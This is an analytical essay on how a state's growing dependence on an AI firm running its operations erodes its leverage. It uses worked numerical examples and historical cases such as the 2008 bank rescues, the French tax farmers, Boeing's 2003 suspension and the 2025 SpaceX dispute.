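Suppose that the reversal cost starts at $4 billion and grows by 25 per cent a year. As in the earlier example, the state would gain $10 billion by punishing a serious breach, so its threat is credible as long as the reversal cost is no more than that. The contract saves the state $1 billion a year compared with the alternative.

| Years since the start | Reversal cost | Total saved so far | Is the threat still credible? |
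|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.8 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 9.8 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 12.2 | 5 | No |

The reversal cost passes 10 about five weeks after the end of the fourth year, though no official decided that it should. The official who handled the fourth renewal could save another 1 by signing, or spend 9.8 on leaving to preserve a threat that the state might never need, so signing was the reasonable choice. A year later, the contract has saved the state 5 in total, but stopping a breach would now cost the state more than the 10 it would gain.

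Slower growth in the reversal cost prolongs the threat more than a lower starting cost does. If the cost began at 2 instead of 4, the threat would last for a little over seven years. If it began at 4 but grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 25, the threat would last for more than nine and a half years. The 25 per cent rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measured growth rate for a government's use of AI.

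The incentives get worse when many agencies use the same firm. Suppose ten agencies contribute equally to the growth and share the saving equally. If one of them refuses to deepen its use, the growth rate falls from 25 to 22.5 per cent, and the government's threat stays credible for about five months longer. That agency gives up its whole saving for a benefit it shares with the other nine. Its head answers for the agency's own budget, and auditors are unlikely to ask how much bargaining power the rest of the government has lost.

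A central buyer such as GSA could consider the effects on the whole government. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing arm, argues that buying separately weakens the government because no single agency has the bargaining power of the whole. She is right about the price at signing, but a central deal also makes it easy for every agency to adopt the same few products at once. GSA publishes the savings from its deals, but lost leverage would be much harder to quantify.

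### Whether dependence has to keep growing

Political scientists usually attribute the power of business to lobbying and to governments' need for firms to invest and create jobs. In *Institutional Sources of Business Power*, Busemeyer and Thelen (2020) add a third source, institutional business power, which arises when a state hands public functions to private firms. Over time, officials stop maintaining their own means of doing the work, and the public gets used to the new provider. The state comes to need the firms' continued commitment more than the firms need to give it. German employers, for example, provide much of the country's vocational training. The state has gradually lost the ability to set up public alternatives on a large scale, so it has to keep employers willing to take part.

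A firm whose AI runs government operations may not have to ask for anything, because officials who dread a stoppage can work out for themselves what it needs. Woll (2019), in *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, compared the bank rescues of 2008 in the United States and five European countries and found that governments, supervisors and central banks had designed them, often against the wishes of individual banks. In her view, the bankers would have been rescued even if they had done nothing during the crisis.

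Health insurance in Belgium and France tests the theory because the two countries started with similar systems and let private insurers in by different routes. In Belgium, a handful of non-profit mutual societies already administered the statutory insurance. In the 1990s, governments under pressure to cut spending let the same societies sell extra cover for what the public scheme no longer paid for. By the end of the 2000s, about 90 per cent of Belgians had it. Commercial insurers complained to the European Commission that the societies had an unfair hold on the market, and in 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium. The ruling gave the government a legal reason and an opportunity to reduce its dependence on the societies, but the government sided with them and opened to competition only a segment that covers about 5 per cent of health spending.

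France considered giving its mutual societies a similar monopoly in the 1980s, but in 1989 it created a market that any insurer could enter if it followed common rules. Commercial insurers expanded, and the industry split into camps that could rarely agree on a strategy. The state kept a specialised regulator, whose staff continued to learn how the business worked. When out-of-pocket costs became a political issue, ministers could blame the market and demand changes. In 2019 the government fixed prices for a range of glasses, hearing aids and dental work so that patients would pay nothing themselves. It later openly considered moving more cover into the public scheme.

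So dependence does not have to grow. France regained some control because it had several suppliers that did not act together, and officials who still understood the work. But it did not take over the business. Two countries are also a small sample, and insurance is easier to divide among rivals than a single national system for assessing tax.

American local governments reverse outsourcing fairly often. Mildred Warner and Amir Hefetz tracked services through national surveys of city and county managers and found that between 2002 and 2007 governments brought services back in-house about as often as they newly contracted them out. Managers tended to blame poor quality or savings that had not appeared. The services surveyed include rubbish collection and road repair, for which a city can buy lorries and hire drivers within months. The findings are good evidence that outsourcing can be reversed,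 but weaker evidence about specialised systems, where the skills are scarce and one firm may hold most of them.

### The firm's interest in seeming indispensable

Dependence would grow even if the operating firm did nothing to encourage it, but the firm has a strong incentive to encourage it. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* examines this incentive at OpenAI. The company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the federal government might act as a "backstop" for its finances. The White House ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. Leicht thinks a bailout was never the main aim, because a company might not recover the public's or investors' trust after one. The impression that the government would not let OpenAI fail is valuable by itself, because it reassures lenders and partners and makes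 politicians more hesitant to withdraw support from the industry.

Leicht doubts that the impression is accurate, partly because governments rescue firms for their political weight, regardless of their stock market value. The American carmakers that Washington saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many voters in Michigan, a state that matters in elections. Lockheed, which it rescued in 1971, built weapons the armed forces needed. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, where few elections are close. It could claim strategic importance as Lockheed did, but a collapse would cast doubt on the claim, since critics would ask why such a vital technology had missed its revenue targets. Other firms could also take over its data centres and hire its engineers, whereas a closed car plant is expensive to convert. And AI is unpopular enough that a politician who paid to save an AI company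 might regret it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a government would rescue OpenAI's shareholders. They apply less to a firm that runs benefit payments, because the state would need to keep the payments going however few people the firm employed. A government could hire the engineers and rent the data centre, but the engineers would need time to get the service running again.

The Friar episode also suggests a limit on the tactic. Saying openly that the government could not let the company fail prompted the government to deny it, so an operating firm does better to let officials reach that conclusion themselves.

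### When the state no longer needs its own staff

Losing enough staff could change whom a government has to please. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold their effort or refuse an order. The paper suggests that this everyday dependence may matter even more than elections. It gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can listen to their people less because they tax them less. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the tax, Kulveit and colleagues expect that other governments would also come to listen less. Competition between countries would add to the pressure, since a state that kept slower human officials might fall behind one that did not.

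The paper is mainly about citizens losing influence over the state, but its argument also bears on the state's relations with the firm that runs its operations. An agency with no human staff has nobody to take the work back, and nobody whose refusal could slow a bad order. If the firm or its industry also supplied much of the tax revenue, punishing it would cut the government's income as well as its services. The government would have replaced its dependence on citizens with dependence on a much smaller group of people.

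Oil states are the paper's main present-day evidence, but the comparison is imperfect because oil does not run ministries. Voters can also still remove a government that neglects them, at least while elections work. The argument describes a possible end point and gives no date for it. The IRS and the British benefits department are far from it, since officials there still make most of the decisions that AI informs.

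### When going back gets cheaper

AI may also make dependence easier to reverse. Until recently, rewriting a large program was so slow and risky that organisations put it off for decades, as the Post Office did. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a developer tool with about 535,000 lines of code, into a different programming language. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

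For a system like Horizon, with its outdated languages, this could remove one of the main obstacles to leaving. Agents can also explain old code, which recovers some of the knowledge lost when staff left. But both rewrites were by software companies working on their own code. A government may have no right to see its supplier's code, and replacing a benefits system also means moving decades of messy records and retraining thousands of staff. It would be reckless to switch without running the old and new versions side by side for a while. These tasks will shrink more slowly than the programming.

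If the service is itself a model, the agency may not need to rewrite much to replace it. It can send the same requests to a rival's model, or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 was a test of this kind of switch.

Migration has to keep getting cheaper to offset growing dependence. In the worked example, halving the reversal cost once would keep the threat credible for about three more years. To keep it credible indefinitely, migration would have to get about 20 per cent cheaper every year, which would cancel out the 25 per cent annual growth in dependence. AI is improving fast enough to make that possible for a time, but the same improvement makes it quicker to add new functions, so dependence may also grow faster.

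Migration tools are little help if one firm's model is far more capable than its rivals'. Suppose only that model can assess complicated business returns accurately. The tax office could move every file and connection to a rival in a week and still be unable to do the work. The work would stop until the rival caught up, which no government can speed up by much. Open-weight models would not help if they were even less capable, or if the only good ones came from a country that the government did not trust with its tax records. The government might even need the leading firm's own agents to migrate quickly, and they would be among the first services it lost if the firm closed its account.

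## What the firm needs from the state and what it can withhold

A firm that closed a government's account would lose the fee, face a claim for breach of contract and give its other customers a reason to find a second supplier. It would also anger the government whose courts, permits and markets it relies on. The firm and the state depend on each other, so each can hurt the other by withdrawing, and the side that needs the other less has the leverage.

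Suppose the state and the firm are negotiating the price of a renewal. If they don't renew, the state loses $15 billion, as in the earlier example, and the firm loses $3 billion. The state would therefore accept a price increase of up to $15 billion to keep the service, and the firm would accept a cut of up to $3 billion to keep the customer. If they settle halfway between those limits, the price rises by $6 billion. A standby supplier that lowered the state's loss to $5 billion would reduce the increase to $1 billion. If the firm also stood to lose $15 billion, the price would not rise even without a standby supplier.

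### Pressure short of a shutdown

The firm has milder options than a shutdown, and officials are more likely to believe it would use them because it would lose less by doing so. If a fault appears in the tax model in February, the firm can send its best engineers that night or put the fault in a queue. A contract can set a response time, but it can't easily specify which engineers work on the fault. Officials may also be unable to tell deliberate delay from a shortage of staff.

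The firm can withhold its newest models. AI companies already choose who gets their strongest products. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, in autumn 2026 Anthropic sold a model called Fable 5.1 widely but offered Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with different safeguards, only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. A tax office excluded from such a programme would keep its existing service, but it might soon face fraudsters with better AI than its own.

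A price rise at renewal is harder to disguise. Economists call it hold-up when a firm uses a partner's sunk commitment to extract better terms after the deal is made. Rivals limit how much the firm can extract, so hold-up works best when its model has no close competitor.

A supplier can also refuse some tasks and carry on with the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Even if a firm refuses on principle rather than to bargain, the government still has to find another way to do the work or give it up.

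The easiest method is to warn ministers that a penalty would disrupt the service. Some warnings are open threats, as when Elon Musk threatened in 2025 to withdraw the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts. A private briefing about the risks of changing supplier might work better, since the warning may be true. But if a firm uses any of these methods too often, the government has a reason to pay for a backup.

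### What the firm cannot supply for itself

An AI firm relies on the state even if it never sells the state anything. It needs courts to enforce its contracts, planning permission and a grid connection for its data centres, and chips from other companies, which also have to obey the government. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a supply-chain-risk designation against Anthropic, a finding that bars a supplier from specified government work. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that his wording, taken literally, would have made a company whose chips were vital to Anthropic's survival stop dealing with Anthropic. The formal notice had not yet arrived, and Axios thought it might be much narrower.

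A government can also restrict where a firm's models are available. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Anthropic also needs money. By November 2026 it had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Sacra. About half of that falls due before 2031. The company had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it will need very fast growth or a lot of new capital. It chose to sell shares on Nasdaq, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that it could sell none until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect.

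The firm's executives need to stay out of prison and keep their property. Independent courts protect them from a vindictive government, but it can still investigate them for years.

Some of these powers would hurt the state as much as a ban would. Cutting off chips or electricity could stop the tax assessments along with everything else the firm does. But delaying a share sale could cost the firm billions without interrupting benefit payments. The law limits this kind of pressure, since a regulator that delayed a sale merely to punish a company would be abusing its powers.

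### Why Wells Fargo gave way and HSBC refused

The bank rescues of October 2008 show how much a firm's other business matters. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the American and British governments wanted all their large banks, healthy or not, to take public money in return for shares. If only the weak banks took it, investors would know which banks were weak, and taxpayers would own shares only in those. The healthy banks did not want the government as a shareholder or the stigma of a rescue.

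Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, compared how the two governments fared. They interviewed senior policymakers, read memoirs and phone logs, and used annual reports to work out where each bank earned its money. If lobbying had decided the matter, the American banks should have done better, because they had more access to politicians, and the Treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs.

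On 13 October Paulson met the heads of the nine largest American banks. The chief executive of Wells Fargo asked why he was there discussing a bailout of the others. Paulson pointed to the regulators present and told him he would get a call the next day saying that his bank was short of capital and could not raise it privately. Wells Fargo was sound, and its market value had fallen 7 per cent since before the crisis, while most of its large rivals had lost 47 per cent. But it earned all its income in the United States, and it took the money. JP Morgan, which was also healthy and earned 75 per cent of its income there, took the money too.

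HSBC was about as healthy as JP Morgan, but it earned only 22 per cent of its income in Britain and made more profit in Hong Kong. It refused the British plan and said it would sue if the government insisted. It sent its "UK man" to meetings with the chancellor instead of its chief executive or chairman. Officials told Culpepper and Reinke that the government had no power to force HSBC to accept the plan. American banks could also have sued, but suing a regulator is a serious step for a bank that will need that regulator's goodwill for decades.

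Culpepper and Reinke call HSBC's advantage an outside option, meaning what a bank gets if it refuses the deal. HSBC could refuse without leaving Britain, as long as it earned enough elsewhere to absorb whatever British regulators might do to it.

The nine American banks received $125 billion, paid a 5 per cent dividend and gave the government warrants, which were rights to buy more shares during the next ten years at the low price of September 2008. The warrants brought in more than $4 billion, most of it from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, none of which had needed the capital. Britain put $111 billion into its two weakest large banks, RBS and Lloyds/HBOS, dismissed their chief executives and demanded a 12 per cent dividend with no warrants. Because the British state now owned much of both banks, it was largely charging itself, although its terms looked tougher than the American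 ones.

France and Germany fit the same pattern:

| Country | Share of income earned at home | Did all the major banks take part? | Estimated result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel 94%, BNP Paribas 47% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |
| Britain | HSBC 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |

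Culpepper and Reinke doubt that HSBC turned down the British government's money simply because 12 per cent was too expensive, since the warrants attached to American capital made it about as costly for a healthy bank. Barclays also turned down the British government's money, and then paid investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi even more.

The study is more convincing about who could refuse than about what refusal cost the public. Three healthy American banks paid roughly $3 billion for their warrants, so similar terms for HSBC would have covered only a small part of Britain's loss. BNP Paribas also fits the study's argument poorly, since it earned more than half its income abroad and still joined the French plan.

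Wells Fargo could have badly damaged the American economy by shutting down, but that would have ruined the bank as well. Paulson threatened the bank's access to private capital, so he did not need to threaten it with the loss of government business.

### Leverage from doing nothing

HSBC had to refuse openly, but banks in other countries gained from failing to organise. *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (Woll 2016) compares France with Germany and Denmark with Ireland, and finds that taxpayers did worse where the banks did not act together.

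The Danish and Irish governments began with similar promises to back their banks, worth 256 per cent of annual output in Denmark and 328 per cent in Ireland. Danish banks already had a private fund for rescuing failing members, and in 2008 they agreed to pay more into it in return for state backing. Nine banks failed, but by 2011 the government was €720 million ahead. Irish bankers approached their government alone or in pairs, never as an industry, and the state bore the whole cost, which by 2011 had reached €35.7 billion, or 22 per cent of Ireland's annual output.

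Woll likens the standoff between banks and government to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A banking collapse would hurt both sides, so if the banks do nothing, the government has to step in and pay. The Irish banks also deceived their government about their condition, so it is hard to say how much of the rescue's cost resulted from their inaction. Woll blames the failure of a joint rescue in Germany on a divided industry, while Culpepper and Reinke blame it on Deutsche Bank's foreign income. The bank's chief executive, Josef Ackermann, said publicly that taking taxpayers' money would be shameful, which fits either explanation.

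A government that banned its operating firm could also struggle to get the firm's rivals to step in. It might ask three of them to share the cost of an emergency takeover. If each waited for the others, the government would have to pay whatever persuaded one of them to start, though none of them had made a threat or broken a rule. Division helps firms in this way when the state needs them to volunteer. French health insurers lost influence when they split into camps, but in their case the state wanted to impose rules on them.

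### The French tax farmers

The kings of France once depended on private firms to collect taxes. In the early seventeenth century they auctioned the right to collect particular taxes in more than forty leases. The buyer, called a tax farmer, usually also lent the crown several years of expected receipts. Johnson's *The Cost of Credibility* describes how often the crown cheated these lenders. More than a third of the leases signed between 1598 and 1655 broke down early. In 1623 the crown forced one farmer, Antoine Feydeau, to sign a bad lease by threatening to default. Three years later he fled the country under pressure to lend more, and the king confiscated his assets. Other farmers could refuse to lend after such a case, but the crown could usually find another bidder.

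From 1661 a cartel of financiers, the Company of General Farms, consolidated the leases. In the eighteenth century it collected about 40 per cent of tax revenue and was one of the crown's largest lenders, so a king who cheated it had few other places to borrow. Financiers who expected repayment would offer more for a lease. Revenue from the farms quadrupled in real terms between 1661 and 1675, though neither trade nor tax rates had risen much. At first, then, the crown benefited from depending on the cartel. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, argue that concentrating the work in a small group also led to investment in tax collection and more uniform taxes in both countries.

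The Company did not punish every breach. The government failed to pay on its short-term notes in 1759, 1761 and 1770, when the treasury was under severe strain, and the Company merely stopped issuing them for a while. Johnson explains this with an economic model by Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, in which a lender with no rivals accepts part payment in wartime and expects full payment in good years. The Company responded more forcefully when the government attacked its own position. In October 1783 the finance minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled its lease. People who held 30 million livres of the notes demanded their money at once, and the Company refused. Thirty of its members then explained to Louis XVI what a default would do to his finances. He dismissed the minister and restored the lease within a week.

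The threat worked partly because so few people had to agree on it. Outside investors could buy a share of a member's seat, which brought in capital without adding votes. These investors included courtiers and the king, so attacking the Company would have reduced the king's own income.

The same hold made the tax system very hard to reform. When the minister Turgot tried in the 1770s, the Company refused to lend him more, and General Farmers were among the enemies who had him removed in 1776. His successor, Necker, got further by paying twenty of the sixty members 1.56 million livres each to leave. He also gave the other forty a law reserving future seats for their sons.

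By 1788 the crown could not cover its expenses and summoned the Estates General, the assembly whose meeting led to the Revolution. Johnson partly blames the Company for the shortfall, though war had already raised the royal debt from 1.2 billion livres before the Seven Years War to 2.3 billion in 1764. The Revolution destroyed the Company, and radicals guillotined one of its members, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

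The Company could pressure a king who needed to borrow again the next year, but not revolutionaries who wanted to abolish the whole arrangement. An operating firm's leverage also depends on the government wanting the service to continue. A new government elected to end the firm's control might accept months of disruption that its predecessor would have done almost anything to avoid.

### How exposed a leading AI firm is

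Anthropic's court statements and share prospectus give unusually good figures on what one AI company needs from its government. In March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector business, told a court that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the blacklisting would immediately remove more than $150 million in recurring revenue tied to defence contracts.

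Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Sacra. If the final quarter matches the third, the year's total will pass $50 billion, and the public-sector sales that Ramasamy expected would be about 1 per cent of it. The disputed Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning that much in a little over a day. A company in this position can afford to refuse a government contract, unlike a defence contractor that depends on government orders.

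Anthropic depends far more on American customers than on the American government. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The other two-thirds or so came from its home market, a share close to JP Morgan's 75 per cent and far above HSBC's 22 per cent. About 47 per cent of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, American companies with their own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

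A government can threaten that larger revenue even though it comes from other customers. Suppose a firm earns 100, of which 1 comes from the government and 66 from other customers at home. Exclusion from government contracts costs it 1. If the dispute also scares off a tenth of the other home customers, the loss rises to 7.6. With a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the expected loss rises from 0.2 to about 1.5, so the government can deter defiance worth seven times as much to the firm.

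In Anthropic's March lawsuit, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and make it more expensive to raise money. He thought the company might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depended on the Pentagon. One financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers had asked how their association with Anthropic might affect them.

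The company made these statements while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to estimate high. Its revenue then rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. The dispute may have slowed its growth, but the damage was clearly survivable. In its prospectus, the company still warned investors in October that the dispute could cause significant reputational harm however the litigation ended, and it raised the possibility of nationalisation, as Nolan reports.

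The June export order was more drastic because it took products away from customers who were not involved in any dispute. Such an order also harms the government. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries. That move would not make American AI companies less dependent on their home market unless they won the foreign customers back.

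Anthropic would find it hard to relocate. A model's files can cross a border in hours, though the government could probably treat the transfer as an export and forbid it. The customers and many of the suppliers would stay behind. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and moving its headquarters would not cancel those contracts. Capital might be the easiest thing to replace, since the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have already invested. Large banks threatened to leave when the United States, the European Union and Switzerland tightened their rules on executive pay, but Culpepper and Reinke, writing a few years later, had seen no exodus.

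## Fines and exclusion from government contracts

A government can exclude a supplier without stopping the supplier's current work. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) bars an excluded firm from new federal contracts but lets agencies continue their existing contracts with it. Such an exclusion is milder than the minister's ban in the hypothetical case, which would stop benefit payments the same day.

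### How exclusion works

An official at each agency can debar a firm, which excludes it from contracts across the executive branch, generally for no more than three years. The official can do this if a court has convicted the firm of, or found it liable for, offences such as contract fraud, bid-rigging, bribery or tax evasion. No court case is necessary if the firm has probably committed a serious breach of a government contract, owes more than $10,000 in overdue federal tax or knowingly failed to report fraud in its contract. The official can also debar a firm for any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on its fitness.

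Suspension is a faster, temporary measure used during an investigation. It requires only "adequate evidence", such as an indictment, and the firm can object only after the suspension has begun. It must end after 12 months if legal proceedings have not started, or after 18 if a prosecutor asks for more time.

Misusing taxpayers' records, as the firm in the hypothetical case did, would probably count as a serious breach. But the official would not have to exclude the firm. The regulation lists 17 factors to consider, including whether the firm admitted what it did, disciplined the people responsible and improved its controls. The official can instead accept an agreement in which the firm promises reforms and stays eligible for contracts.

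Exclusion is a more credible threat than an immediate ban because existing contracts can continue. In the worked example, an immediate ban stops the service for six months and costs the state 2 × 6 + 3 = $15 billion, against a gain of $10 billion. If the contract still has four months to run and the state starts work on a replacement at once, the service stops for only two months and the cost falls to 2 × 2 + 3 = $7 billion. The threat is credible if the contract has at least two and a half months left, assuming the firm maintains the service properly until the contract ends.

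Agencies cannot easily extend an excluded firm's existing contracts. They may not add work, use an option to extend the contract or place new orders from a government price list unless the head of the agency finds a "compelling reason" and records it in writing. The pressure to lift the exclusion grows as a contract runs out. In January 2004 the purchasing agency GSA lifted its suspension of the telephone company MCI, formerly WorldCom, three days before a long-distance contract expired, which allowed the government to extend the contract. Federal investigations of the company were still going on. *Suspension and debarment*, a 2005 article by Amey, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the case.

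Officials may exclude a firm only to protect the government, "and not for purposes of punishment". A court could overturn a debarment that was meant to punish, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. This weakens the threat. An official who counted only the $2 billion or $3 billion gained by stopping the firm's misconduct, and not the deterrent effect on other firms, would not accept $7 billion of disruption. The official could argue that deterring other firms also protects the government, but the firm's lawyers would call that punishment.

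Congress has made some exclusions mandatory. A contractor that underpays workers on federal building projects faces a three-year ban that the agencies buying from it generally cannot waive. But officials can choose whether to exclude a firm for fraud or bribery. The supply-chain-risk designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026 comes under separate law.

### When only the excluded firm can do the work

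The regulation does not define a compelling reason, but several agencies give their own examples. The Defense Department's supplement to the regulation lists several in DFARS *209.405 Effect of listing* (2025), including urgency, the needs of national defence, and cases where only the excluded contractor can provide the goods or services. The health department, which runs the Medicare insurance programme, also lists urgency and sole availability in HHSAR *309.405 Effect of listing (compelling reason determinations)*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *2009.405 Effect of listing*, allows a waiver where refusing to deal with the firm "would seriously harm the agency's programs" and keep the agency from doing its job.

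Under that last test, the more harm an agency would suffer without a firm, the more easily it can justify a waiver, so exclusion is weakest against the firms that are hardest to replace. If no rival can run the benefits system, the firm's managers can expect the agency to have a lawful reason to keep buying from them whatever an investigation finds.

But a waiver cancels only part of the penalty, because an agency can keep buying the one service it cannot replace and still refuse to buy anything else from the firm. That could be expensive for a firm that sells many things to the government, but it would hardly affect one whose only government business is the irreplaceable service.

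The government is rewriting its purchasing rules, and GSA already requires its own buyers to follow an interim version of this part, which keeps the waiver for compelling reasons.

### Why large contractors are rarely on the list

In 2005 the government had about 43,000 individuals and businesses on its exclusion list, and Amey found that none was a large contractor. This alone proves little, because there are few very large contractors and many small ones. But POGO counted 280 instances of proven or alleged misconduct by the ten biggest federal contractors between 1990 and 2003. It then asked 12 agencies for records about their top contractors, and only one replied that it had ever considered excluding any of the contractors POGO had named.

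The ten contractors paid more than $2.97 billion in fines, settlements, restitution and clean-up costs for their misconduct, or about $21 million per company per year. The largest had annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars. A settlement did not necessarily interrupt business. On 1 March 2005 Titan, a defence contractor accused of breaking anti-bribery laws, agreed to pay $28.5 million. The next day the Navy gave it a contract worth up to $125 million.

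Defenders of the system reply that exclusion exists to protect the government from bad suppliers, so it makes no sense to exclude a firm that has already reformed. A large company can dismiss the managers responsible and hire compliance staff, but a small one can't dismiss a wrongdoer who is also its owner. This could explain much of the difference in how large and small firms are treated, even if the government depended on neither.

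But dependence on contractors also influences exclusion decisions, and some defenders openly accept this. Warnock (2012), an Air Force lawyer, observes in *Principled or Practical Responsibility* that exclusions of large contractors are brief and often waived, while agencies debar small ones for years over comparatively minor offences. Warnock thinks a government that relies on a handful of firms for its most sophisticated equipment arguably cannot risk a stricter policy. Steven Shaw, who decided exclusions for the Air Force, disagreed, saying he had always been free to do the right thing regardless of the effect on the supply of particular goods. The procurement scholar Steven Schooner wrote that a generation of officials had learned to see suspension and debarment as "paper tigers".

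The defenders' reply answers the charge of unfairness, but it makes exclusion a weak threat. A large firm that expects to stay eligible by reforming after investigators catch it has less reason to behave well beforehand.

### Boeing's suspension

The Air Force did exclude one very large supplier. In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to launch military satellites on a new generation of rockets, and Boeing won most of the work. An inquiry later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units and three former employees. The suspension would still apply to the units if Boeing reorganised them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*.

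The Air Force also transferred seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from three more (Jablonski, *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*). Peter Teets, the official in charge, put Boeing's lost revenue at about $1.2 billion (Warwick, *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*). The suspension was supposed to take 60 to 90 days but lasted 20 months, the longest for any major defence contractor until then.

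Two decisions during those months show how much it mattered whether another company could do the launch. In September 2003 the Air Force gave Boeing a compelling-need waiver to launch a spy satellite from Vandenberg, its base in California, because no other company could do the job at the time, according to *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003). Ten weeks later it needed to launch another satellite for the same intelligence agency from Cape Canaveral in Florida, where Lockheed could also launch. Lockheed got that contract without competition because Boeing was still suspended, according to *Officials announce EELV contract award* (Air Force Print News, 2003). Boeing received three waivers in all, for launches worth more than $100 million together.

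The Air Force also reduced its dependence on Boeing by letting Lockheed develop its own launch capability at Vandenberg. But excluding Boeing made the Air Force depend more on Lockheed. When Teets lifted the suspension in March 2005, he said it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems". Boeing repaid the $1.9 million cost of the investigation and accepted a retired general as an outside compliance officer. The Air Force planned to help pay for the upkeep of Boeing's rocket facilities, as it had done for Lockheed.

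So the exclusion was real and expensive for Boeing. The Air Force could impose it because a rival could take most of the launches, but wanting to keep two suppliers gave it a reason to end the exclusion. The two companies then merged their rocket businesses in December 2006, leaving the Air Force with one supplier for its most important launches until it approved SpaceX in 2015.

### The quarrel with SpaceX

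By 2025 SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts. It launched military satellites and was building a network of hundreds of spy satellites. Its Dragon capsule, which it flew under a NASA contract worth roughly $5 billion, was the only American spacecraft that could take astronauts to and from the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had performed so badly on its first crewed flight in 2024 that its two astronauts came home in a Dragon.

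Musk ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive until the end of May, then publicly attacked the president's tax-and-spending bill. On 5 June Trump wrote on social media that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied the same day that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He reversed this within hours, after a stranger online advised both men to cool off.

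Trump didn't withdraw his own threat. "We'll take a look at everything," he told reporters the next day. Reuters reported that the White House had ordered the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of Musk's contracts so that it could retaliate quickly if Trump decided to. One of its four unnamed sources said the review was "for political ammunition". The Pentagon was also considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defence system.

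On 9 June a GSA official asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for a scorecard listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether any viable competitor existed, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a July Wall Street Journal report. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to national defence or NASA's missions, though some remained under scrutiny.

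The government used the scorecards to request much of the information it needed to judge whether its threat was credible, but it sent them out four days after Trump made the threat. The answers may also have weakened any later threat, because SpaceX could read in the newspapers that officials considered most of its contracts too important to cut.

Musk's threat was not very believable either. Withdrawing Dragon would have cost SpaceX a valuable contract and given the government a strong reason to pay for a replacement. It would also have alarmed other customers. Musk's unpredictability had already led other countries to look for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025).

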